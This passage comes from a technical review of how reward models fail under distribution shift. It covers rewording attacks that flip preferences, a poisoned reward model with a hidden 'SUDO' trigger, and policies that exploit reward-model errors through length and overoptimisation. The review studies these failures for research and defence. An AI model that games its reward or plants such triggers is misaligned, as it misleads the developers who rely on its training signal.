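| Reasoning followed by a scalar head | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The prompted judge had not been trained on preference labels and was by far the worst on familiar data, yet it beat the explicit model on both unfamiliar tests. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the judge for ranking answers as the labels did raised its accuracy on RM-Bench by 3.5 points but lowered it on PPE Correctness by 3.2 points. On the coding questions in PPE Correctness, its accuracy fell from 56.9% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning can evidently reduce the general ability of reasoning models too.

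Lee and colleagues propose the design in the last row of the table. One copy of the language model writes an assessment of each answer and gives it a mark out of ten. A second copy, with a scalar head, reads the prompt, the answers and the assessment, and computes each score from the backbone's vector just before the written mark. Training rewards the first copy for assessments that make the scalar head's predictions more accurate. The combined design did better than either design alone on all three measures, so the written assessment seems to be the useful part and a written mark a poor summary of it.

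Written reasoning did not help on every test. On the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, the explicit model scored 64.1%, the combined design 55.4% and the trained reasoning model 52.3%. The explicit model also did best on familiar safety data. Each result comes from a single training run, and the explicit model again had to score each answer separately while the others read all the candidates together. Reasoning also takes more compute, since each assessment could run to 8,192 tokens, whereas a scalar head produces its score without generating any text.

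Small models may gain less from reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar-head models outperformed generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion, while scalar-head models gained little even at 70 billion. In *Think Twice* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 64.3 over three benchmarks, below even the weaker scalar-head models. In the same comparison, a 70-billion-parameter scalar-head model scored 95.1 on RewardBench but only 70.9 on RM-Bench. These comparisons include models with different training data, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of the readout than the matched experiments.

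### Reasoning judges as a source of reward

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs than judges that answered directly, but no better at training policies for creative writing. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels. Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from its labels. Some reasoned before choosing a story, and others answered at once.

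The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge keeps labelling them. They rated the policies by Elo, a scale based on head-to-head comparisons, which the gold judge decided. In seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judge produced the better policy. At their best points, the answer-only judges' policies led by an average of 126 Elo, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. After peaking, the reasoning judges' policies fell by 130 Elo on average, compared with 60 for the answer-only judges' policies.

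More training could make a reasoning judge more accurate but worse for training a policy. One judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version produced the better policy. In another comparison at the same size, a policy optimised against a trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo and then fell to 501. A policy trained for just as long with the original, untrained judge ended at 542.

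Raychev and colleagues do not conclude that reasoning itself caused the harm. The judges also differed in training, with the reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning and the answer-only judges by supervised learning on the verdict. The gold judge was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may have favoured the same kinds of stories as the answer-only judges. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those of the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. A high rating also did not guarantee variety, since in one of those settings 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

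## How much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

The loss depends heavily on what has changed. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased prompts and answers from RewardBench, which typically lowered the accuracy of public reward models by 8 to 16 percentage points. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by almost nothing. In *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), a reward model trained on Python problems ranked 84% of answers about US history correctly. Another, trained on pairs in which the better answer was always shorter, got nearly every pair wrong when the better answer was longer.

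A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret when the new pairs may be harder to judge. The explicit reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on chat were less accurate on maths and code than on new chat pairs, but nobody knows how much of that gap comes from the difficulty of the questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering the original pairs without changing which response is better, or by training a second reward model on the new data to see how accurate a model can be there.

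### Random words

LeVine and colleagues translated posts and summaries to separate prompt shift from response shift. They also ran an early test that varied the shift in finer steps. It used a DeBERTa reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, trained on data that included the Reddit summaries. At each word of the text, with a set probability, they inserted a random English word, deleted the word or replaced it. A higher probability took the text further from the training data. They corrupted the posts, the summaries or both, with ten random repetitions of each test.

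Accuracy fell as the corruption increased, and it fell further when the corruption was in the summaries. LeVine and colleagues also measured whether the reward model's confidence fell along with accuracy. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its own choice, σ(|margin|). A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 0.8. The calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 pairs right at a confidence of 0.8, and 58 of another 100 at 0.6. The gaps are 10 and 2 points, so the calibration error is 6 points.

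The translated text gave these results:

| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 | 87% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 | 81% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 | 86% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 | 84% |

The last column is the average confidence, inferred by adding the calibration error to the accuracy. This sum equals the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin. On that assumption, translating the summaries lowered accuracy by almost 7 points but confidence by only about 1 point.

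With random words, the gap between confidence and accuracy was largest at moderate levels of corruption. Accuracy fell faster than confidence at first, so the model became more overconfident. With heavier corruption of the summaries, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on clean text. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful, because a model that is right half the time with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but cannot help choose an answer. Results on the translations resembled those on text with about 15% corruption, which is in the range where the gap is largest.

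LeVine and colleagues say that random words don't represent any real-world shift, and that the original labels may no longer hold when the corruption is heavy. If half the words in the better summary are random, it may no longer be the better one, and a reward model score counted as an error may be correct. Text about a new topic or from a new language model is usually fluent, whereas random words damage fluency first.

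### Detecting unfamiliar input

Because confidence is unreliable just when the shift is moderate, LeVine and colleagues tried a different warning sign, the energy score, which they adapted from work on ordinary classifiers. For a prompt x and answers y₀ and y₁ it is

S = −log [exp r(x, y₀) + exp r(x, y₁)]

A higher energy score is supposed to mean less familiar input. Rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 give an energy score of −2.20, and rewards of −1.0 and −2.5 give 0.80. The margin is 1.5 in both cases, so the confidence is the same 0.82, but the energy score rises because both rewards are lower. It requires only the reward model's outputs, so it can be used when the training data and internal vectors are secret.

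In a classifier, a high raw score for a class suggests that the input resembles that class's training examples. This reasoning applies imperfectly to reward models, because training lowers the scores of rejected answers however familiar they are. Two bad answers to an ordinary question can therefore look less familiar than two good answers to a strange one. The arbitrary offset C(x) is also a problem, because adding it to both scores lowers the energy score by exactly C(x).

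The method had modest success detecting unfamiliar inputs. A random pair with both the post and summaries in a foreign language had a higher energy score than a random English pair 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 73% when only the summaries were translated and 63% when only the posts were. With a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the method misclassified between 60% and 72% of the other. A developer could use it to monitor a large stream of inputs for a change, but not to judge reliably whether any one pair is unfamiliar.

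### Rewording and reformatting

Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to RewardBench pairs, all meant to preserve the right order. They tested ten reward models that were near the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024, seven with scalar heads and three generative. The models had learned from their developers' own mixtures of preference data. This selection of results covers two scalar-head models from the developer Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, and a 70-billion-parameter generative model from the same developer. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the change, in per cent:

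| Change | Scalar head, 8B | Scalar head, 27B | Generative, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the text | 91 → 92 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
| One word deleted from each text | 91 → 89 | 83 → 79 | 92 → 90 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped in half the words | 91 → 84 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 88 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91 → 75 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
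| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped (maths) | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Misleading comments added (Python) | 93 → 22 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

Starting accuracies differ between rows because some changes apply only to some pairs. Lookalike letters are almost invisible to a person but turn familiar words into rare sequences of tokens, while a paraphrase changes the words but keeps them ordinary. Both lowered accuracy far more than quotation marks or a missing word did. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues made only small manual checks that they kept the original meaning, so a few apparent errors may be cases where the paraphrase changed which answer is better.

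The maths result has a clearer cause. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading marked "Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. Scores for the correct solutions fell and scores for the wrong ones rose, so part of the original accuracy came from the format. Not every model depended on the format. InternLM2, a 20-billion-parameter scalar-head model, was 94% accurate before the swap and 95% after.

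For the Python test, they added the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. Comments don't change what a program does, but this test is deliberately adversarial, and someone skimming the code might also be misled. Adding "bad" to both programs hardly affected the 8B and 70B models.

The scalar-head model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place to another under 18 of the 28 changes. Even where accuracy held up, the scores often moved a lot, which could make reinforcement learning unstable. Later models don't seem to have solved the problem. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on chat data under ten kinds of perturbation. It found statistically significant effects from all ten for both of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models it lists, and from six for the older 27B model in the table. This isn't evidence that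 the newer models are worse, because significance doesn't measure the size of an effect.

Wu and colleagues reduced the losses by training on paraphrases. Their reward models learned from HelpSteer2, which rates single answers, and the loss for an answer y with rating s and paraphrase ỹ was

[r(x, y) − s]² + α [r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)]²

with α = 10. The second term penalises any difference between the two scores. Trained without it, the model fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat pairs and from 70.6% to 54.1% on difficult ones. With the penalty, it went from 90.5% to 82.6% and from 66.4% to 57.7%. It therefore gave up 3 to 4 points on the original wording and gained about as much on the altered text. The benefit extended to changes quite unlike paraphrasing, and on difficult chat it came almost entirely from them, because the loss on paraphrases themselves barely moved (6.6 points to 6.4).

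### Do reward models use the prompt?

When LeVine and colleagues replaced the Reddit posts with completely random words, accuracy fell less than they expected. Nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful to random words, so the remaining accuracy must come from the summaries alone, perhaps from their fluency or length. At low levels of corruption, a small drop could instead reflect robustness, since a post with a few wrong words still has a recognisable gist and a good judge should still pick the better summary. The random-word result doesn't prove that the reward model ignores readable posts, but it does show that a model could ignore them and still do fairly well on this test.

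Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the experiment by encoding only the prompt in a simple cipher and leaving both answers unchanged. Rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, is common on the internet, and language models have some practice with it. Rot-2, which moves each letter two places, is rare. A reward model that decoded the prompt should therefore do much better with Rot-13. Six of the seven scalar-head models scored between 60% and 68% with Rot-13 and between 59% and 66% with Rot-2, so they probably decoded neither and scored the answers without using the prompt. The seventh fell from 92% to 28% with Rot-13 and 19% with Rot-2, so it evidently tended to score the worse answer higher when the prompt was encoded. The two 70-billion-parameter generative models did better with Rot-13 than with Rot-2, by 6 and 11 points.

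Most of these models had scored between 79% and 92% with readable prompts, so they do use the prompt on RewardBench, but they can use it badly. When Wu and colleagues put a copy of the better answer at the start of the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, one 8B model's accuracy fell from 87% to 44%. Its accuracy would not have changed if its choices did not depend on the prompt.

A stronger test keeps the answers readable but uses a prompt that reverses which one is correct. Clymer and colleagues did this with instructions that asked for an unhelpful answer. A reward model trained on US history questions picked the answer that followed the instruction in only 12.4% of pairs. Training directly on the task raised accuracy to 100%, so the language model could recognise what the instruction required. Ordinary preference data rarely require a reward model to learn this, because the helpful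 answer is nearly always labelled as better.

### Rewordings chosen to flip the preference

The changes in reWordBench were the same for every model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a harsher test that keeps changing a pair of answers until the reward model's ranking of them reverses. The researchers started from pairs that the model had ranked correctly. Their first method paraphrased the answers. They used the gradient of the score to find the five most influential positions in each answer, had GPT-4o reword the text there without changing its meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times. A second method added a stock phrase to the end of each answer, a warning after the better one and praise after the worse one, and tried up to five such pairs of phrases.

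One question asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The reward model correctly preferred an answer giving August 2, 1776 to one that said "July 4, 1776." The researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a remark to the wrong answer that it was helpful and safe. The reward model then scored the wrong answer higher.

In another example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. One reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead of alcohol, and the other expresses happiness that the user is enjoying the drink and asks how they feel without it. The reward model preferred the first reply. After paraphrasing, the first reply began "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to" but still recommended breathing exercises, and the model preferred the second reply.

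The study used 2,312 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's human preference data. The first two reward models in the table scored highly on RewardBench, Beaver was trained for safety, and the last learned from data in which 10% of the examples were deliberately poisoned:

| Reward model | Accuracy before | Correct pairs flipped by paraphrase | Correct pairs flipped by stock phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
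| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

If we count the flipped pairs as wrong, paraphrasing lowered the first model's accuracy from 62% to about 37%. This is a worst case because the method keeps searching until it succeeds, and a random paraphrase would lower accuracy less. The stock phrases are also less neutral than the study assumes. Adding a warning that a correct answer is misleading makes the answer worse, and some people would also rate it lower.

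The poisoning adds a hidden trigger, the word "SUDO". When the prompt contained this word, the poisoned model reversed 92.5% of its correct choices. For a prompt asking which US state produces the most peaches, the model normally preferred the answer "California" to "Georgia", but adding the trigger to the prompt made it prefer "Georgia", even though both answers were unchanged.

#### Finding and repairing the flips

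The researchers looked for signs of these reversals inside the reward model by applying a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to the vectors from its twelfth layer. They averaged each feature over the tokens of an answer, took the absolute difference between the two answers' averages, and trained a small classifier on these differences to tell flipped pairs from unaltered ones. On paraphrases for the Skywork Llama model, the classifier was 94.6% accurate, while one that used the original vectors was near chance (50.9%). Accuracy fell to 72.5% on paraphrases written by Claude instead of GPT-4o and to 83.1% on new stock phrases, so some of the classifier's success came from recognising one rewriter's style or one set of phrases.

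There were two repair methods, neither of which retrains the reward model. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features that the altered text increased most. Residual correction adds a learned adjustment to the score:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) + w · LayerNorm(z(x, y)) + b

Here z is the vector of averaged features, LayerNorm rescales it, and training chooses w and b. The training loss rewards a correct order with a margin of at least 1 on altered pairs and penalises any adjustment on ordinary ones. By construction, the reward model began with 0% accuracy on the altered test pairs and 100% on their originals. To check for side effects, the researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 before and after the repair, without rewording the benchmark. These are the results, in per cent, after fitting the repairs to paraphrases of the harmlessness pairs:

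| Reward model | Flips repaired by steering | Flips repaired by correction | RewardBench 2 before | After steering | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 20.5 | 87.0 | 81.4 | 87.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | 44.0 | 33.3 | 83.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 |
| Beaver 7B | 25.5 | 65.3 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 31.8 |
| Poisoned 7B | 35.4 | 26.6 | 41.8 | 41.2 | 43.4 |

Correction left general accuracy intact, but most paraphrase flips remained in three of the four models. Steering lowered the Qwen model's score on RewardBench 2 by 23 points. A control experiment on the poisoned model also casts doubt on steering as a fix for paraphrase flips. Suppressing 200 randomly chosen features repaired 34.8% of the flips, nearly the same share as suppressing the selected features.

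The methods worked much better on crude manipulation than on paraphrases. Correction repaired between 81% and 100% of the flips caused by stock phrases. Steering repaired 95.1% of those caused by the hidden trigger, compared with 14.1% when random features were used. Stock phrases and triggers activate a few distinctive features, while a paraphrase spreads its effect over many features that also carry legitimate meaning. Unfamiliar wording in ordinary use is more like the paraphrases, so the methods are least effective on the inputs for which reward models are most likely to need them.

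### New subjects, languages and harder problems

Clymer and colleagues built their testbed, GENIES, in 2023 to study whether reward models trained on tasks people can check also work on tasks people can't. It contains 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training and another for testing. ChatGPT wrote many of the answers. The main experiments fine-tuned LLaMA 30B with LoRA on about 650 examples per dataset.

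Many large changes of subject reduced accuracy only slightly. The transfer from Python to US history was one example. In another, a reward model trained on easy visual puzzles, presented as text, scored 75% on much harder ones. A model trained on ordinary Python achieved 96% of the attainable accuracy on a version of Python with altered syntax. In a comparison of models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger models generalized better across changes of this kind.

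Reward models often did worse on test pairs that the researchers designed to expose a particular mistake. In the simplest example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids answering in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often preferred the answer in capitals. On a full set of such prompts, a reward model trained on maths scored 45.6%, compared with 91.9% for one trained on the task itself. A reward model trained on visual puzzles scored 13.2% on trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, but 94.4% on a test of sycophancy. Overall, larger models did no better on these tests.

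The reward models often chose the answer that the language model had assigned a higher probability before fine-tuning. A rule that picks the answer with the higher average log probability per token agreed with the reward models on 70% of test pairs, while the reward models agreed with the correct labels on only 66%. This would explain why a change from code to history reduces accuracy only slightly, since good answers to both tend to be probable text, and why the reward models fail on pairs where the right answer is unusual. The researchers found only weak evidence that the reward models had learned "probable text is better" as a shortcut from their training pairs. They suspect that models more readily learn features during fine-tuning if those features were common in pretraining.

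GENIES reports many of its results as a gain over this probability rule:

gain = (S − Z) / T

S is the trained reward model's accuracy on the new data, Z is the rule's accuracy, and T is the accuracy attainable by training on the new kind of data. For the shift from shorter to longer preferred answers, the gain was 0.00 for the reward model and 0.52 for random guessing. Guessing has an accuracy of 0.5, so subtracting the two gains gives S = 0.5 − 0.52T, which is about zero when T is close to 1. The reward model had learned to prefer short answers and nothing else that mattered. When the training data was mostly English and the new answers were in Spanish, the same calculation gives an accuracy of roughly 85%, so changing the language reduced accuracy much less than reversing the length preference.

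#### Maths verifiers on new exams

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested reward models built on GPT-4 that judged solutions to maths problems. One, the outcome model, learned only whether a solution's final answer was correct. The other, the process model, learned from human labels on individual steps and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Both trained on solutions to MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The researchers then took questions from recent science and maths exams, released after GPT-4's pretraining data had been collected. For each question, the reward model chose one of 100 solutions. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, served as a comparison:

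| Exam | Questions | Outcome model | Process model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

These percentages are shares of questions solved, not of pairs ranked correctly, so they don't show how much accuracy the reward models lost. Comparing the models with majority voting is more informative. On MATH, both reward models beat the vote, the outcome model only slightly. The process model still did best on every new exam, which Lightman and colleagues take as evidence that it tolerates a modest shift. The outcome model did worse than the vote on all three AP exams and beat it only on the AMC, a maths competition and therefore the exam closest to its training data. Each exam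 has 45 questions, so a single question changes the score by over 2 percentage points, but the outcome model's deficit in all three AP subjects suggests that its scoring transferred poorly.

Two later studies found good transfer in more specialised settings. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model that marks answers right or wrong was a better source of reward than fixed rules on two datasets from outside its training domains. Its task is easier than judging open-ended answers, because it can compare each answer with a reference. *SoliReward* (2025) reports that a reward model that detects physical errors and deformities in generated videos was 78.5% accurate on familiar data and 80.1% accurate on unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar set may have been slightly easier, but there was no sign of a serious loss of accuracy.

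### Answers better than those in the training data

Language models improve faster than people relabel preference data, so a reward model often has to judge answers that are better than any it was trained on. Training a policy also shifts its answers away from those in the reward model's training data. To detect this shift, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends monitoring the distribution of scores and looking for answers with unusually high scores but weak support from independent checks.

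Few studies have directly measured how much accuracy reward models lose on newer models' answers. GENIES approximates this by training reward models on pairs of poor answers, one worse than the other, and testing them on pairs in which both answers are better. For instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the gain was 0.09 for the fine-tuned reward model and 0.38 for random guessing. By the same calculation as before, the reward model's accuracy was about 20–25%, so it usually preferred the worse of two good answers. The features it had learned to distinguish poor answers from very poor ones must have led it to prefer the worse answer when both were good.

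This shift was one of the 15 hardest in GENIES and is probably not typical. The testbed's two other shifts in quality, one using Reddit replies and the other using programs with different numbers of bugs, were not among the 15. The Alpaca result also comes from a 2023 language model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples. It shows that a reward model can fail badly on better answers to the same kind of prompt, but it is weak evidence of how often current reward models do.

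## What happens when a policy is trained against a reward model outside its domain?

Training a policy exposes the reward model to both prompt shift and response shift. Developers usually want to train on more prompts than labellers have seen, and the policy's answers change as it learns. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, concludes that most of the inputs a reward model scores during policy training are out-of-distribution.

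A reward model's errors do more harm when a policy is trained against it than on a fixed test set, where the mix of overrated and underrated answers stays the same. Training makes the policy produce more overrated answers and fewer underrated ones, so the scores become too high on average even though the reward model doesn't change.

### Why high scores tend to be overestimates

Suppose that a score is the gold reward plus a random error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with score s then has an expected gold reward of

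s · V_gold / (V_gold + V_error)

where V_gold and V_error are the two variances. If both are 1, the best of 16 answers scores about 2.5 on average, but its expected gold reward is only 1.25. A perfect reward model would have picked an answer with a gold reward of about 1.77. The errors average zero over all answers, but an answer with a large positive error is more likely to win.

This kind of error wastes some of the optimisation without making the policy worse, because the expected gold reward still rises with the score. For gold reward to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring answers, as they may well be if those answers are unlike the training data. Suppose that a reward model scores ordinary answers perfectly, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one answer in 1,000 is of a strange kind that the labels never covered, with a gold reward of −2 and a score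 of 5. Best-of-n sampling then gives these averages:

| n | Score of the chosen answer | Gold reward of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −0.1 |

With 1,000 samples per prompt, a strange answer appears 63% of the time, and when one does, it nearly always gets the highest score. Reinforcement learning can end up favoring the same answers with fewer samples per prompt, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common in the next batch.

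### The gold and proxy experiments

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022. Their gold standard was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher, and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from up to 90,000 of those labels. In the main experiments, a policy with 1.2 billion parameters then optimised each proxy. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

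best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The peak is at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, gold reward peaks at d = 2, with a gain of 1. That is 4 nats, or about what you get by picking the best of 150 answers. Halving β moves the peak to 16 nats and doubles the gain. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

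Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so a policy could gain more before gold reward fell. More labels also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data left gold reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Adding a KL penalty did not increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

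They attribute the downward bend mainly to the proxies' failures on out-of-distribution answers, and interpret the decrease in β as a gain in robustness. They base this interpretation on the fitted curves and did not separately measure how unfamiliar the answers were.

The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO that train a policy without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the fit using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

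#### How much optimisation the labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the KL budget, the largest divergence a developer allows, should depend on the number of comparisons M. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that no policy with a KL budget of K can gain more than

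σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. A policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of N normal values lies at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Once the budget K exceeds this logarithm, raising it further can't help and may cause overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising K by only about 2.3 nats.

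Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters agreed with this slow growth. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain in gold reward was closely proportional to √(log M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √(log M)), but √M fitted much worse (0.80). The test prompts were new but came from the same source as the training prompts. The theorem also assumes that a label on one answer gives no information about similar answers, so it ignores the ability to generalise that makes reward models useful.

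### How small errors grow

An exact formula for the damage comes from Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They consider the optimal policy from the derivation of DPO, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. Write the proxy's score as r* + N, where r* is the gold reward and N is the error. The multiplier then splits into exp(r*/λ) · exp(N/λ). Training on the proxy therefore gives the policy that the gold reward would have produced, with each answer's probability further multiplied by exp(N/λ) and rescaled. The gold reward lost is

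Cov[r*, w · (1 − exp(N/λ) / A)]

The covariance is over the starting model's answers. Here w is exp(r*/λ) divided by its average over those answers, and A is the average of exp(N/λ) over answers from the gold-trained policy. If N is the same for every answer to a prompt, the bracket is zero and the policy loses nothing, so the arbitrary constant C(x) does no harm. Otherwise, the extra weight on an overrated answer grows exponentially with its error and with 1/λ.

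For example, suppose that the starting model gives a good answer, worth 1, 99.9% of the time and a bad one, worth 0, the rest of the time. The proxy scores the good answer correctly but gives the bad one a 2:

| λ | Share of bad answers after training on the proxy | Gold reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.96 |

The loss eventually stops growing exponentially, because it can't exceed the difference between the two answers. But only about one in a thousand of the starting model's answers is the bad one, so testing on them would give almost no warning. The paper also proves that, for a given spread of gold rewards, the loss is at most a constant times the proxy's root-mean-square error on the starting model's answers. In the worst case that constant is exp(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest possible absolute score. With B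 = 2 and λ = 0.1 it exceeds 10¹⁸, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry training puts no limit on N, because the labels record which answer is better but not by how much. This is true when each pair has a single label, but many labels per pair determine the margin, as in the toy problem of Zhu and colleagues. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test their formula by training on flawed proxies. In their other experiments, three common training methods, including DPO, gained far less reward than the theory allows for the same KL divergence, so real policies may not follow the formula closely.

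Developers often use a tiny penalty or none. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and thought even this might be unnecessary. With λ at zero, the fully optimised policy would give only the highest-scoring answers, so the main safeguard is stopping training long before then.

### Which prompts to train on

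*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in a series of reinforcement learning stages. The first stage used a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. The researchers found that prompts outside the reward model's training distribution often made this stage unstable, or even caused training to collapse, because the scores were inaccurate or misleading. They therefore took the prompts for this stage from the reward model's preference data.

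They also removed prompts about maths and competitive programming, since later stages could check those answers by rule or by running the code. In early experiments that kept the maths prompts, the policy's score fell by 2% on AIME25, the 2025 edition of a difficult American maths exam.

Larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers. Correcting for length and formatting removed much of its apparent gain on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was far more stable, the corrected ArenaHard score was the highest, and accuracy on AIME25 was about 3% higher than with the smallest. The reward models' RewardBench scores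 barely reflected this difference, at 92.0 for the smallest and 95.2 for the largest.

The team could train against the smallest reward model for longer, but with mixed results. With a KL penalty, the best version before collapse came at step 350. Changing how the loss averaged over tokens moved this to step 550, and squashing the reward scores into the range −1 to 1 moved it to step 950. The ArenaHard scores for these three versions were 46.6, 48.7 and 50.8, but corrected for length and style they were 43.1, 46.6 and 45.8, so the last extension added little beyond length or style. Training against the 72-billion-parameter reward model did not need these measures.

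Reusing the reward model's prompts gives up one of the main advantages of a reward model, which is that it can score answers to unlabelled prompts. The policy then trains only on the kinds of request in the preference data. Response shift also remains, and the reward model may have memorised mistaken labels for those prompts. Response shift helped in one respect. The reward model had not been trained on unfinished reasoning, so it usually gave low scores to answers that ran out of space, which discouraged rambling.

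*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, reports that using unfiltered chat prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding. The recipe also excludes prompts with complex instructions or tasks for agents, because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met all the constraints.

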